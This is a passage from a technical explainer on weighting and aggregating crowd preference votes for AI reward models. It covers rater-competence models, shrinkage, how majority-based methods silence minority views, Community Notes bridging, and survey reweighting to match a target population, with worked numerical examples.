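| 0.41 | 60% | 56% | 55% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 65% | 63% |
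| 2.20 | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 79% | 91% |

The two models make nearly the same predictions for close pairs but differ on obvious ones. Crowd-BT caps the unreliable rater's accuracy at 80 per cent, which fits someone who sometimes clicks without looking. The competence model predicts that she will get nearly all the obvious pairs right, which fits someone who reads carefully but can't detect small differences. A project can include some very easy pairs to find out which model fits its volunteers better.

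The competence model makes the same predictions if every score is doubled and every competence is halved, so the software has to fix the spread of the scores. The predictions also stay the same if the signs of all the scores and competences are reversed. This means the developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, and has to assume that most people are trying to answer correctly.

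### Tests on faces and reading passages

In August 2026, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, published a new way of fitting the competence model, which they call BoRaEM. Like Dawid–Skene, it alternates. With the scores fixed, it calculates each rater's competence from

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the score gap in the direction she voted, so it is positive when she chose the higher-scored item and negative otherwise. The factor $\kappa_i$ comes from a mathematical device that replaces the logistic curve with a simpler quadratic one, and it starts at 1/4 for small gaps. Suppose a rater makes ten comparisons with gaps of 1 and picks the higher-scored item in seven. The sum of the gaps is 7 − 3 = 4, so her competence is 4/(2 × 2.5) = 0.80, and further rounds move it to 0.85. With the competences fixed, the method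 then solves a set of linear equations for the scores and repeats.

Shejole and colleagues tested it on two sets of comparisons by crowdworkers, who are usually paid. In the first, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, and the researchers checked the resulting order against the real ages of the people pictured. In the second, 624 people made about 11,800 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read, and the researchers checked the order against standard reading levels. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

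| Method | Face ages | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Competence model, earlier fitting method | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Competence model, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

For face ages, the gain over plain Bradley–Terry is one pair in 500. That may be because the collection's creators had already removed workers who failed gold items, which left few bad raters to identify. For reading passages, Crowd-BT did best, gaining about one pair in 50. On this evidence, the choice between Crowd-BT and the competence model matters little. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 7 seconds on the faces, while Crowd-BT took 138.

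The differences became much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters, who chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or reversed their answers. As the share of bad raters rose to 44 per cent, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate on both collections, while the competence models and Crowd-BT lost little accuracy. A project therefore has good reason to use one of these models if it expects sabotage or can't screen its visitors, but it should expect much less benefit if it has already filtered out careless voters.

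Another approach in the comparison, FactorBT, models unreliability by assuming that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to something irrelevant, such as which one appears on the left. It scored 79.16 and 69.47 per cent. A voting site could use FactorBT to account for position, which the site can record for every vote. Using it for length would be riskier, because the developer would be assuming that nobody has a good reason to prefer a longer answer.

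### Too few labels for each person

The results so far come from people who each supplied a fair number of labels, about 61 for the faces and 19 for the passages. In simulations with 500 raters of varying competence and no saboteurs, Shejole and colleagues found plain Bradley–Terry more accurate than the competence models when labels were scarce. Their smallest test had 2,000 labels, or four per rater. Estimating 500 competences from so little data adds more error than the weighting removes.

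Arena averages fewer than four votes per identifier, so a voting site would be in the same position for most of its visitors. The competence models did better even with few labels when the simulated raters' competence ranged from 1 down to −1, so that about half of them tended to reverse their answers, but few real crowds include so many raters like that. BoRaEM's mathematical guarantee doesn't settle whether these models help when labels are few, because it requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. For the faces, that product is about 37 million, or 150 times the number of comparisons.

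The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each volunteer's estimated accuracy towards the group average, and moves it most for those who have supplied few labels. Suppose volunteers are right 75 per cent of the time on average. A project could add 12 imaginary results to everyone's record, nine right and three wrong. A newcomer who gets four out of four then has an estimated accuracy of 13/16, or 81 per cent, instead of 100, and one who gets one out of four has 10/16, or 63 per cent, instead of 25. The imaginary results matter much less for a volunteer with 36 correct answers out of 40, whose estimate is 45/52, or 87 per cent, instead of 90. A project can choose how many imaginary results to add by checking how much its well-tested volunteers differ in accuracy, adding more if they barely differ.

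### Shrinkage in rating scales

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the same idea to people's use of a rating scale. Some raters give high scores to everything, and some spread their scores more widely than others. PEBS takes a reward model's score and converts it into a prediction of one person's rating from 0 to 100, using a slope and an offset for that person. The weight on her own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

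where $\tau^2$ measures how much people truly differ and $V$ is the uncertainty in her own estimate, which falls as she gives more ratings. The remaining weight goes to the average for everyone.

Raj's main test used 1,394 of the paid participants in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of conversations and ratings. For the offset, $\tau^2$ was about 116 and the variance of a single rating was about 552. The weight on a person's own offset is therefore 116/(116 + 552/3), or 39 per cent, with three ratings, 56 per cent with six and 81 per cent with twenty. If someone's first six ratings are ten points higher than the average would predict, PEBS estimates that she is about 5.6 points more generous than average.

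PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a participant's held-out ratings by 8.6 per cent, from 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody to 23.3. Fitting each person separately, without shrinkage, gave an error of 23.7. The improvement from PEBS fell to 5.9 per cent when Raj held out whole conversations, which is closer to predicting what someone will think of a new subject. Nearly all of the improvement came from the offset, so the participants differed mainly in how generously they rated.

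PEBS outperformed a single conversion once a person had given five ratings, whereas separate fits needed about twenty to match the single conversion. With about three ratings, PEBS did slightly worse than using the average, so Raj recommends waiting until a person has given five. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of people. People with few ratings and unusual habits are most at risk because the formula pulls them furthest towards the average, and Raj advises auditing the effect on minority raters.

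These results don't carry over directly to volunteers' votes. Changing a person's slope and offset normally leaves the order of her scores unchanged, so PEBS doesn't normally change which of two responses she is predicted to prefer. The share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.3 per cent both with and without PEBS. On MultiPref, a collection in which people choose between responses on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18 per cent improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5 per cent. For votes between two responses, a project should shrink each volunteer's estimated accuracy, as in the example with 12 imaginary results.

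### Reliability estimates in language-model training

Huang and colleagues tested in July 2026 whether such estimates improve a trained language model. They used MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 recruited annotators, some of them experts, and about four judgments of each pair. Their method has three steps:

1. It applies Dawid–Skene to infer the true label of each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, which is the average of the correct entries in her matrix.
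2. It discards pairs whose inferred answer is a tie.
3. It trains the policy by direct preference optimisation or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

Each pair's weight is calculated from the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, a measure of disagreement that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Under the published formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. Even an evenly split pair therefore counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

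Most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among three labels. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. Shrinkage would have moved their scores towards the average instead of marking these annotators as unreliable.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, each with three methods, on two datasets, and measured each result in three ways on two automated benchmarks. The reliability-aware version did better than ordinary training in 32 of the 36 comparisons, significantly so in 15. The four declines were small and all occurred with Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger of the two starting models. The table shows some of the MultiPref results as win rates against an older GPT-4 model.

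| Model and training method | Benchmark | Ordinary | Reliability-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | Arena-Hard | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Arena-Hard | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 73.1% | 80.1% |

Reliability-aware training produced the largest gains with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that needs no reference model. Training Llama-3-8B on the second dataset with SimPO alone had made the model much worse than its starting point, and reliability-aware training recovered part of the lost performance.

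It is less clear whether the gains came from knowing which annotators were reliable. Dawid–Skene classified 29 per cent of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under simple voting, so the new version trained on far fewer disputed pairs, which could also explain the gains. Huang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing judgments that annotators had marked as unsure. That helped less, but it removed only 4 per cent of the judgments. A better control would discard the same number of disputed pairs using simple vote counts.

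The second dataset, HelpSteer2, gives another reason for doubt. It has no annotator identities, so the researchers treated the first judgment of every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. These six "annotators" had scores from 0.48 to 0.70, which suggests that the order of the judgments wasn't random, but none of the scores belongs to an actual person. The method still brought gains on this dataset, so its benefit may come largely from how it treats disagreement. That would also explain why it gives the least weight to subjective pairs, where annotators may simply want different things.

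### Demographics are a poor guide to reliability

A project has no data on a new volunteer's accuracy, and most volunteers leave before it can collect much. It could compensate by using her age, education or first language, shrinking her estimate towards the average for volunteers like her instead of the average for everyone.

The little evidence available suggests that this would gain almost nothing. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM's participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) explained their individual slopes and offsets. After correction for the number of tests, only gender had a detectable effect, accounting for 1.8 per cent of the variation in offsets. This evidence is indirect, because slopes and offsets describe how people use a scale, not how often they are right. Nobody seems to have tested whether these characteristics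 explain how accurately volunteers judge AI answers.

Starting each volunteer's estimate from a group average can do harm. Suppose a project measures average accuracies of 80 per cent for native speakers of English and 70 per cent for everyone else, because its test questions use difficult English. A native speaker's first vote then has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and another volunteer's has a weight of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The second volunteer starts with 61 per cent as much influence as the native speaker, even if all her questions will be in her own language. If the group average counts as 12 imaginary results, it still makes up three-quarters of her estimate after four labels, and most visitors have left by then.

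The problem is worse when reliability is measured by agreement with other raters. If most volunteers are young men, young men will agree with the consensus more often on matters of taste. Their group then receives a higher starting reliability, which moves the consensus further towards their choices in the next round of estimation. A group with few volunteers would have less influence both because it supplies fewer labels and because each of its labels receives less weight.

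It is fairer to start every volunteer at the same average reliability and adjust each estimate only based on what that volunteer does. Results on gold items and, as in Space Warps, the amount of practice with feedback are better evidence than group membership. If a subject needs special knowledge, such as Danish grammar or tax law, the project can test for it with a few factual questions.

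## Telling mistakes from minority opinions

Latent rater models assume that each question has one correct answer, so they count a preference for a different kind of answer as a mistake and can reduce a minority's influence to nothing. A project team therefore has to decide which disagreements are errors before correcting any. Several methods can help, but each misses some cases.

### How a minority loses its vote

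Suppose four-fifths of a site's raters belong to one group and one-fifth to another. The groups favour the same answer on half of the pairs and opposite answers on the other half. Each rater votes for their group's favourite 90 per cent of the time, so the two groups are equally careful.

On a contested pair, the majority's favourite gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent, of the votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.05 under the Bradley–Terry model. Given plenty of votes on each pair, a latent rater model labels the majority's favourite as correct every time. By that standard, members of the majority are right 90 per cent of the time. Members of the minority are right 90 per cent of the time on agreed pairs but 10 per cent on contested ones, so they average 50 per cent, the same as someone who clicks at random.

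The accuracy weights described earlier give each majority member's vote a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and each minority member's vote a weight of ln 1, or zero. Only the majority's votes now count, so its favourite's share on contested pairs rises from 74 to 90 per cent and the score gap rises from 1.05 to 2.20. The weights also discard the minority's votes on the agreed pairs, where they were as informative as the majority's.

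The damage grows with the share of contested pairs. If a quarter of the pairs were contested, the minority's apparent accuracy would be 70 per cent, and the weighting would raise the majority's share on those pairs to 83 per cent. If three-quarters were contested, the minority's apparent accuracy would be 30 per cent and its weight would be negative, so the model would count each minority vote as a vote for the opposite answer. Adding a difficulty term for each pair doesn't help, because the contested pairs aren't hard, and the majority picks its favourite as reliably on them as on other pairs.

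*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, notes that such models assume each item has a single true answer and treat disagreement as noise around it. The models also assume that raters make errors independently.

Both assumptions fail in the example, and the second failure can be detected in the data. Two members of the minority give the same answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each were right half the time and erred independently, they would agree only 50 per cent of the time.

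### Three roles for a rater

Whether a dissenting label can be a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, raters answer as the developers would, so the developers can overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tested applicants for agreement with the researchers' rankings.

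In the evidence role, raters give developers information they don't already have. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, or a community's belief, such as whether it considers a word offensive. Developers who ignore this evidence are reasoning badly, even if they disagree with it.

In the authority role, raters have some right to decide. Coyne argues that this role is needed because reasonable people persistently disagree about some questions that no fact or social convention settles. Raters' choices on these questions can't be evidence of a correct answer. They count because of who the raters are, much as a legislature's choices do. For raters to have this standing, Coyne says they must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developers must agree to let them decide.

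Coyne uses "authority" to mean only that raters' choices give developers a binding reason to act that doesn't depend on the raters knowing more. A serious objection is that raters usually judge a quality such as harmfulness, which seems to give developers only a reason to believe something, rather than to act. Coyne replies that many questions are too open-ended to fit this description, and that "Which do you prefer?" needn't be a request for evidence about anything.

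Critics could also say that raters can't have independent authority when the developers write the questions and control the process. Coyne compares the arrangement to a government setting up an independent agency. But the law often protects such an agency from the government that created it, while a developer can usually discard unwelcome votes without telling anyone.

Volunteers select themselves, so they don't meet Coyne's first condition, and their votes alone can't settle a political question for everyone. Those votes are evidence of what the volunteers want, and may also be evidence of what a wider population wants if the developer can correct for who took part.

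### Which disagreements to correct

A label can be mistaken only if there is a standard outside the votes, such as facts or the developer's own guidelines. When the question is what a community likes or how to settle an open dispute, the votes themselves are the standard, so a careful dissenting vote can't be an error.

| Question for the rater | Role | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer gives the right dose? | Evidence about a fact | Infer one answer, with more weight for accurate raters |
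| Which reply follows the guidelines better? | Extension | Correct labels that depart from the guidelines |
| Is this joke offensive? | Evidence about a community | Keep the share of people on each side |
| Should the model take sides in a political dispute? | Authority | Keep every vote and apply a decision rule chosen in advance |

The usual rule in the last case is to follow the majority. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. The minority in the example loses on every contested pair, so majority rule is harder to justify there.

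Coyne leaves matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, mainly to the developers, who own the product and have a reputation to protect. A developer may therefore overrule volunteers who like exclamation marks. But the developer is choosing to ignore a preference, so the disagreement shouldn't count as a mistake in the volunteers' reliability scores.

Most votes on a comparison site mix these questions, since a single click can reflect both accuracy and tone. Coyne mainly recommends splitting such judgments into separate questions and processing each according to its role. A voting site could ask "Does either answer contain a factual error?" separately from "Which do you prefer?", perhaps on only a random sample of votes to limit the extra clicks for volunteers. It could then use a latent rater model for the first question and plain vote shares for the second.

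Coyne also advises against judging raters by their agreement with one another, or with the developers' labels, where the votes make up the standard.

### Testing whether people agree with themselves

Some votes express no preference. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same political questions months apart and found that many gave nearly random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this study in *Position* and propose testing whether a rater's judgments stay consistent over time, across rewordings that keep the meaning, across changes in presentation order, and across different items that involve the same value.

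How often a person repeats her own choices doesn't depend on how many others share her tastes. In the example, members of both groups would repeat a choice 82 per cent of the time if their lapses were random, and a random clicker would do so 50 per cent of the time. Weighting people by this measure would leave the minority's influence intact and keep the contested share at 74 per cent if nobody clicked at random.

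Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing collections. In PRISM, whose participants were paid, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One person rated the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot. They attributed four of the other five to errors in the rating process and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe a small set of known contradictions, so they don't show how common each problem is among all ratings.

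In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated prompts for harmfulness, 16.7 per cent of the ratings on pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. They also found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and they concluded that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points, so the scale may make strict raters look consistent. If so, the filter partly selects for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering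 improves a reward model.

A rater can also be consistently wrong. Someone who misremembers how many grams are in an ounce will make the same error every time and pass every repeat test. Another person may read "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect this second problem. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the question, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

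The tests also require more votes than most volunteers give. A site that had each person judge ten pairs twice and required seven matching choices would keep 91 per cent of the careful raters in the example, but also 17 per cent of the random clickers.

### A separate truth for each group

If a project records which group each rater belongs to, it doesn't have to assume that one answer is correct for everyone. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a latent rater model that infers one answer per group for each item. The model assumes that a rater either gives her group's answer or ignores the question and labels the item by her own habit. Her competence is the probability that she gives her group's answer.

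In the example, this model could recover both groups' favourites if it had enough labels. The minority would no longer look like random clickers, because the model would give everyone a competence of about 0.8. The figure is 0.8 because someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still picks her group's favourite on half of those.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with the same 80/20 division. They created 150 annotators and 500 items, gave each item five labels, and varied how often the groups disagreed and how often people labelled at random. As disagreement increased, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three other one-truth methods became less accurate about the minority's view. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's view and remained about as accurate for the majority. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the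 most similar one-truth model.

The simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so this test favours it. Even then, small groups needed many more labels. For a group that made up 30 per cent of annotators, five labels per item gave 92 per cent accuracy. For a group that made up 10 per cent, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy than that. This is mostly because many items get no label from a small group. With five randomly assigned labels per item, 17 per cent of items get none from the larger group and 59 per cent get none from the smaller one. Recruiting or assigning more members of the small group would therefore help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

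On real politeness ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments better than classifiers trained on majority votes or raw labels. NUTMEG did not significantly improve predictions for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to the recorded demographic groups.

That result points to NUTMEG's main weakness for preferences, which is that it allows only one truth within a group. A woman who disagrees with most other women therefore gets a low competence score, just as the minority did under the one-truth model. Earlier evidence from paid participants showed much disagreement within such groups. NUTMEG also overestimates disagreement between groups that nearly always agree, and it needs group labels that sites such as compar:IA don't collect.

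### Grouping raters by agreement

A project without demographic information can look for groups in the votes. In the example, two raters match 82 per cent of the time if they belong to the same group and 50 per cent of the time if they don't, so software could separate the groups using votes on the shared pool. Random clickers match everyone 50 per cent of the time, including one another. They therefore agree with the majority as often as minority raters do, but minority raters agree with one another more often than random clickers do.

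Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested this idea on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. Their method works as follows:

1. It measures how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items both have labelled, after allowing for agreement by chance.
2. It treats low agreement as distance and sorts the annotators into clusters.
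3. It takes a majority vote within each cluster, which gives every item up to one label per cluster.
4. It trains a classifier to predict each cluster's label, then takes a majority vote of the predictions.

Clustering was possible in only 15 of the datasets, because in the others the same few people had labelled everything. In most of those 15, it beat training on the overall majority vote. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the best clustered version scored 71.8 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the three categories, compared with 23.5 for the majority-vote version. But 55 per cent of these posts are negative, so a classifier that called every post negative would score about 24. The majority-vote version seems to have learned almost nothing, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of clustering.

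The final test also compared the predictions with the overall majority's labels, so a method can do well on it without preserving any of the minority's opinions. Another problem is that Belay and colleagues usually set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item, which doesn't depend on how many viewpoints exist. None of the datasets contains preferences between AI answers.

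Agreement within a cluster doesn't show that its members are honest or right, either. The next table adds a bot to the example that always picks the longer answer, assuming that length is unrelated to correctness and to both groups' tastes.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority's favourite | Repeats own choice | Agrees with similar raters | Gold items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 90% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
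| Minority member | 50% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Length-picking bot | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Agreement with the majority can't distinguish the labelers in the last three rows. Repeated items and clustering separate the minority from the random clicker, but a group of identical bots looks like a minority whose members agree unusually often, until it fails the gold items. People who share a factual misconception are even harder to detect, because they fail only the gold items on that subject.

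### Community Notes and agreement across divides

The largest system that gives credit for agreement between opponents is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the original description of the system, predict the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

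$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the user's leniency and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a line of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right in politics. Their product is positive when user and note are on the same side and negative when they aren't. The software infers all these numbers from the ratings by minimising

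$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The penalty on the first group of terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes as much as possible to viewpoint before attributing anything to a note's general helpfulness. X publishes a note only if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks. This way of choosing content is called bridging.

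The formula also works for other kinds of votes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using it on "agree" votes to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders supported.

In the running example, bridging moves the result in the opposite direction from a one-truth model. A vote for the majority's favourite counts as 1, and the two groups sit at +1 and −1 on the line. On a contested pair, the average vote is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. If we ignore the penalties, the viewpoint term adds 0.4 for one group and subtracts 0.4 for the other, which leaves 0.5, an even split. The one-truth model raised the majority's 74 per cent to 90, whereas bridging lowers it to 50 and shrinks the score gap to zero, so neither result matches what the raters as a whole preferred.

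The result depends on the two groups being equally far from zero, which the votes alone don't guarantee. The penalties help determine where zero lies, so a developer can't assume that bridging gives two groups of different sizes exactly equal influence.

For factual notes, bridging has worked better than a simple vote. In an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note selected by the bridging formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes that at least 84 per cent of raters had called helpful. Perceived helpfulness was also higher for the bridging formula's notes than for notes selected by the other methods, by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

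Its caution has a cost. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The heavy penalty on $i_n$ has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. With $k$ real ratings, the average rating must exceed what the model expects from the raters' leniency and viewpoints by

$$0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

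which is 0.76 for ten ratings and 0.44 for a hundred. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other check in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main scoring model, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

This delay affects small communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 7.76 per cent of Greek notes but 10.85 per cent of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent.

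### Disagreements that bridging misses

Bridging can account only for divides that its model includes. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the formula with two lines of viewpoint instead of one. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of left and right, and adding it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second line, but 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. The one-line model rates such a note as less helpful to people in general and doesn't capture that one side of the second divide liked it. Some of these notes may in fact be less helpful, so the gap doesn't measure how many X should have published.

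The way a site rewards its raters can also hide minority opinions. In September 2022, the service began scoring raters by whether they agreed with a note's final status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes.

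One would expect these changes if people had started voting for the likely winner. But the service relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scores. A volunteer site can easily avoid the risk by not rewarding people for agreeing with others.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are once the model has accounted for their viewpoints. For each rater, they average the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings, then weight that rater's ratings by the inverse of the average. On later Community Notes data, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7 per cent.

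In the running example, the average squared difference would be 0.09 for both groups and 0.25 for a random clicker, so the minority would keep its full weight and the clicker would get about a third as much. This holds only if the model includes the divide between the groups. Otherwise, a minority member would get about a third of a majority member's weight, and the method would again treat her opinions as noise. The second divide that Andreou and Sirivianos found suggests that this could happen in practice.

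For a reward model, the greater concern is that bridging favours inoffensive answers. Suppose someone asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. A blunt reply pleases 90 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority, a gentle one does the reverse, and a noncommittal one pleases 60 per cent of each. If the majority makes up 80 per cent of the population, overall approval is 74, 26 and 60 per cent. With the two groups equally far from zero, bridging scores the replies at 50, 50 and 60, so the policy would learn to be noncommittal.

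This effect follows from the formula, but the studies of Community Notes don't show how large it would be for chatbot answers. A developer may accept it for questions about elections, where a reply that both sides can tolerate has some value. For matters of taste, the plain vote share describes the raters better, and training separate rewards for the two groups would avoid choosing one reply for everyone.

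## Reweighting volunteers to match a target population

If volunteers don't resemble the target population, a developer can give some of them more weight than others, as survey researchers have long done with unbalanced samples. The weights reduce bias if recorded characteristics such as age and sex explain how volunteers' tastes differ from other people's. They can't correct differences that nobody recorded, and they usually make the results less precise.

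### Whom the reward should represent

The developer has to choose the target population before calculating any weights. Current users are a strong choice for matters of style because they read the answers every day. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a survey that sampled only AI users. Weighting it to match all adults would have added bias by making the sample look more like people who don't use AI. The researchers instead built targets for AI users. For industry, they multiplied each sector's share of the workforce by its rate of AI use.

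The two targets can differ a lot. Pew's February 2026 survey implies that if there were as many Americans under 30 as aged 50 to 64, the younger group would make up 62 per cent of their combined ChatGPT users. But people who dislike a product's answers tend to stop using it, so weighting to current users favours the tastes of people the product already suits.

All adults in a country are a better target when the model answers questions about elections or immigration, since its answers may affect people who never use it. They are also the easiest population to match, because a census counts them. However, the weights only give more influence to volunteers who are similar in age or education to people who don't use AI, and can't add those people's own opinions.

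Sometimes the people affected by a model are neither its users nor the general public, such as benefit applicants whose claims are assessed by caseworkers using a model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes letting a jury of personalised reward models choose between answers, and argues that the jury should represent the people the decision affects. In Freedman's simulations, changing the jury's members could substantially change the outcome. Official statistics seldom describe groups like these applicants, so the developer may need the benefit office's own records.

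A project with volunteers in many countries must also decide how much weight to give each country. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) discuss leaving the countries unweighted, weighting them equally, or weighting them by population. Equal weights would give Luxembourg as much influence as China, while population weights would let the largest countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three justifiable and open to criticism. A developer who can't decide can calculate the results for two populations and see whether the choice matters.

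### Weighting by one characteristic

Suppose a pool of 1,000 volunteers is 89 per cent men, as in OpenAssistant's survey, and the target population is half men and half women. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool.

| Group | Volunteers | Share of pool | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 890 | 89% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Women | 110 | 11% | 50% | 4.55 |

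Half of the result now depends on 110 people, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+CV^2}$$

where $w_i$ is each person's weight and $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the squared weights add up to about 2,554, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,554, or about 392. The margin of error on an evenly split question grows from about 3.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

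If 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women prefer a long answer to a short one, the long answer's share is 58.4 per cent unweighted and 52.5 per cent weighted. Under the Bradley–Terry model, weighting reduces the reward gap between the two answers from 0.34 to 0.10. If the male and female volunteers are typical of men and women in the target population, weighting removes a bias of nearly six percentage points, which is well worth the loss of precision.

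With only 50 votes, weighting would make the estimate less accurate. Five or six votes would come from women, and the weighted share would typically be wrong by about 11 points, compared with 9 for the unweighted share. In this example, weighting starts to help at about 110 votes.

A developer can also cap the largest weights. Capping the women's weight at 3 raises the effective sample size to about 542, but it also raises the long answer's share to 54.0 per cent, which brings back 1.5 percentage points of the bias.

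### Weighting by several characteristics

The example uses post-stratification with one characteristic. With several characteristics, the developer divides the population into cells, such as women aged 35 to 44 with a degree, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight. The developer must know the size of every cell in the target population and have at least one volunteer in each. Four characteristics can easily produce 300 cells, which leaves about three volunteers per cell on average in a pool of 1,000.

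Raking needs only the population's totals for each characteristic, such as the share of women and the share of people under 35. Suppose 680 of the 1,000 volunteers are under 35, but only 30 per cent of the target population is. The software first adjusts the weights so that the share of women matches the population's. It then adjusts them to match the age groups, which slightly changes the share of women, so it repeats both steps until all the totals match.

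| Group | Volunteers | Final weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 600 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Men 35 and over | 290 | 1.25 | 36% |
| Women under 35 | 80 | 2.04 | 16% |
| Women 35 and over | 30 | 11.2 | 34% |

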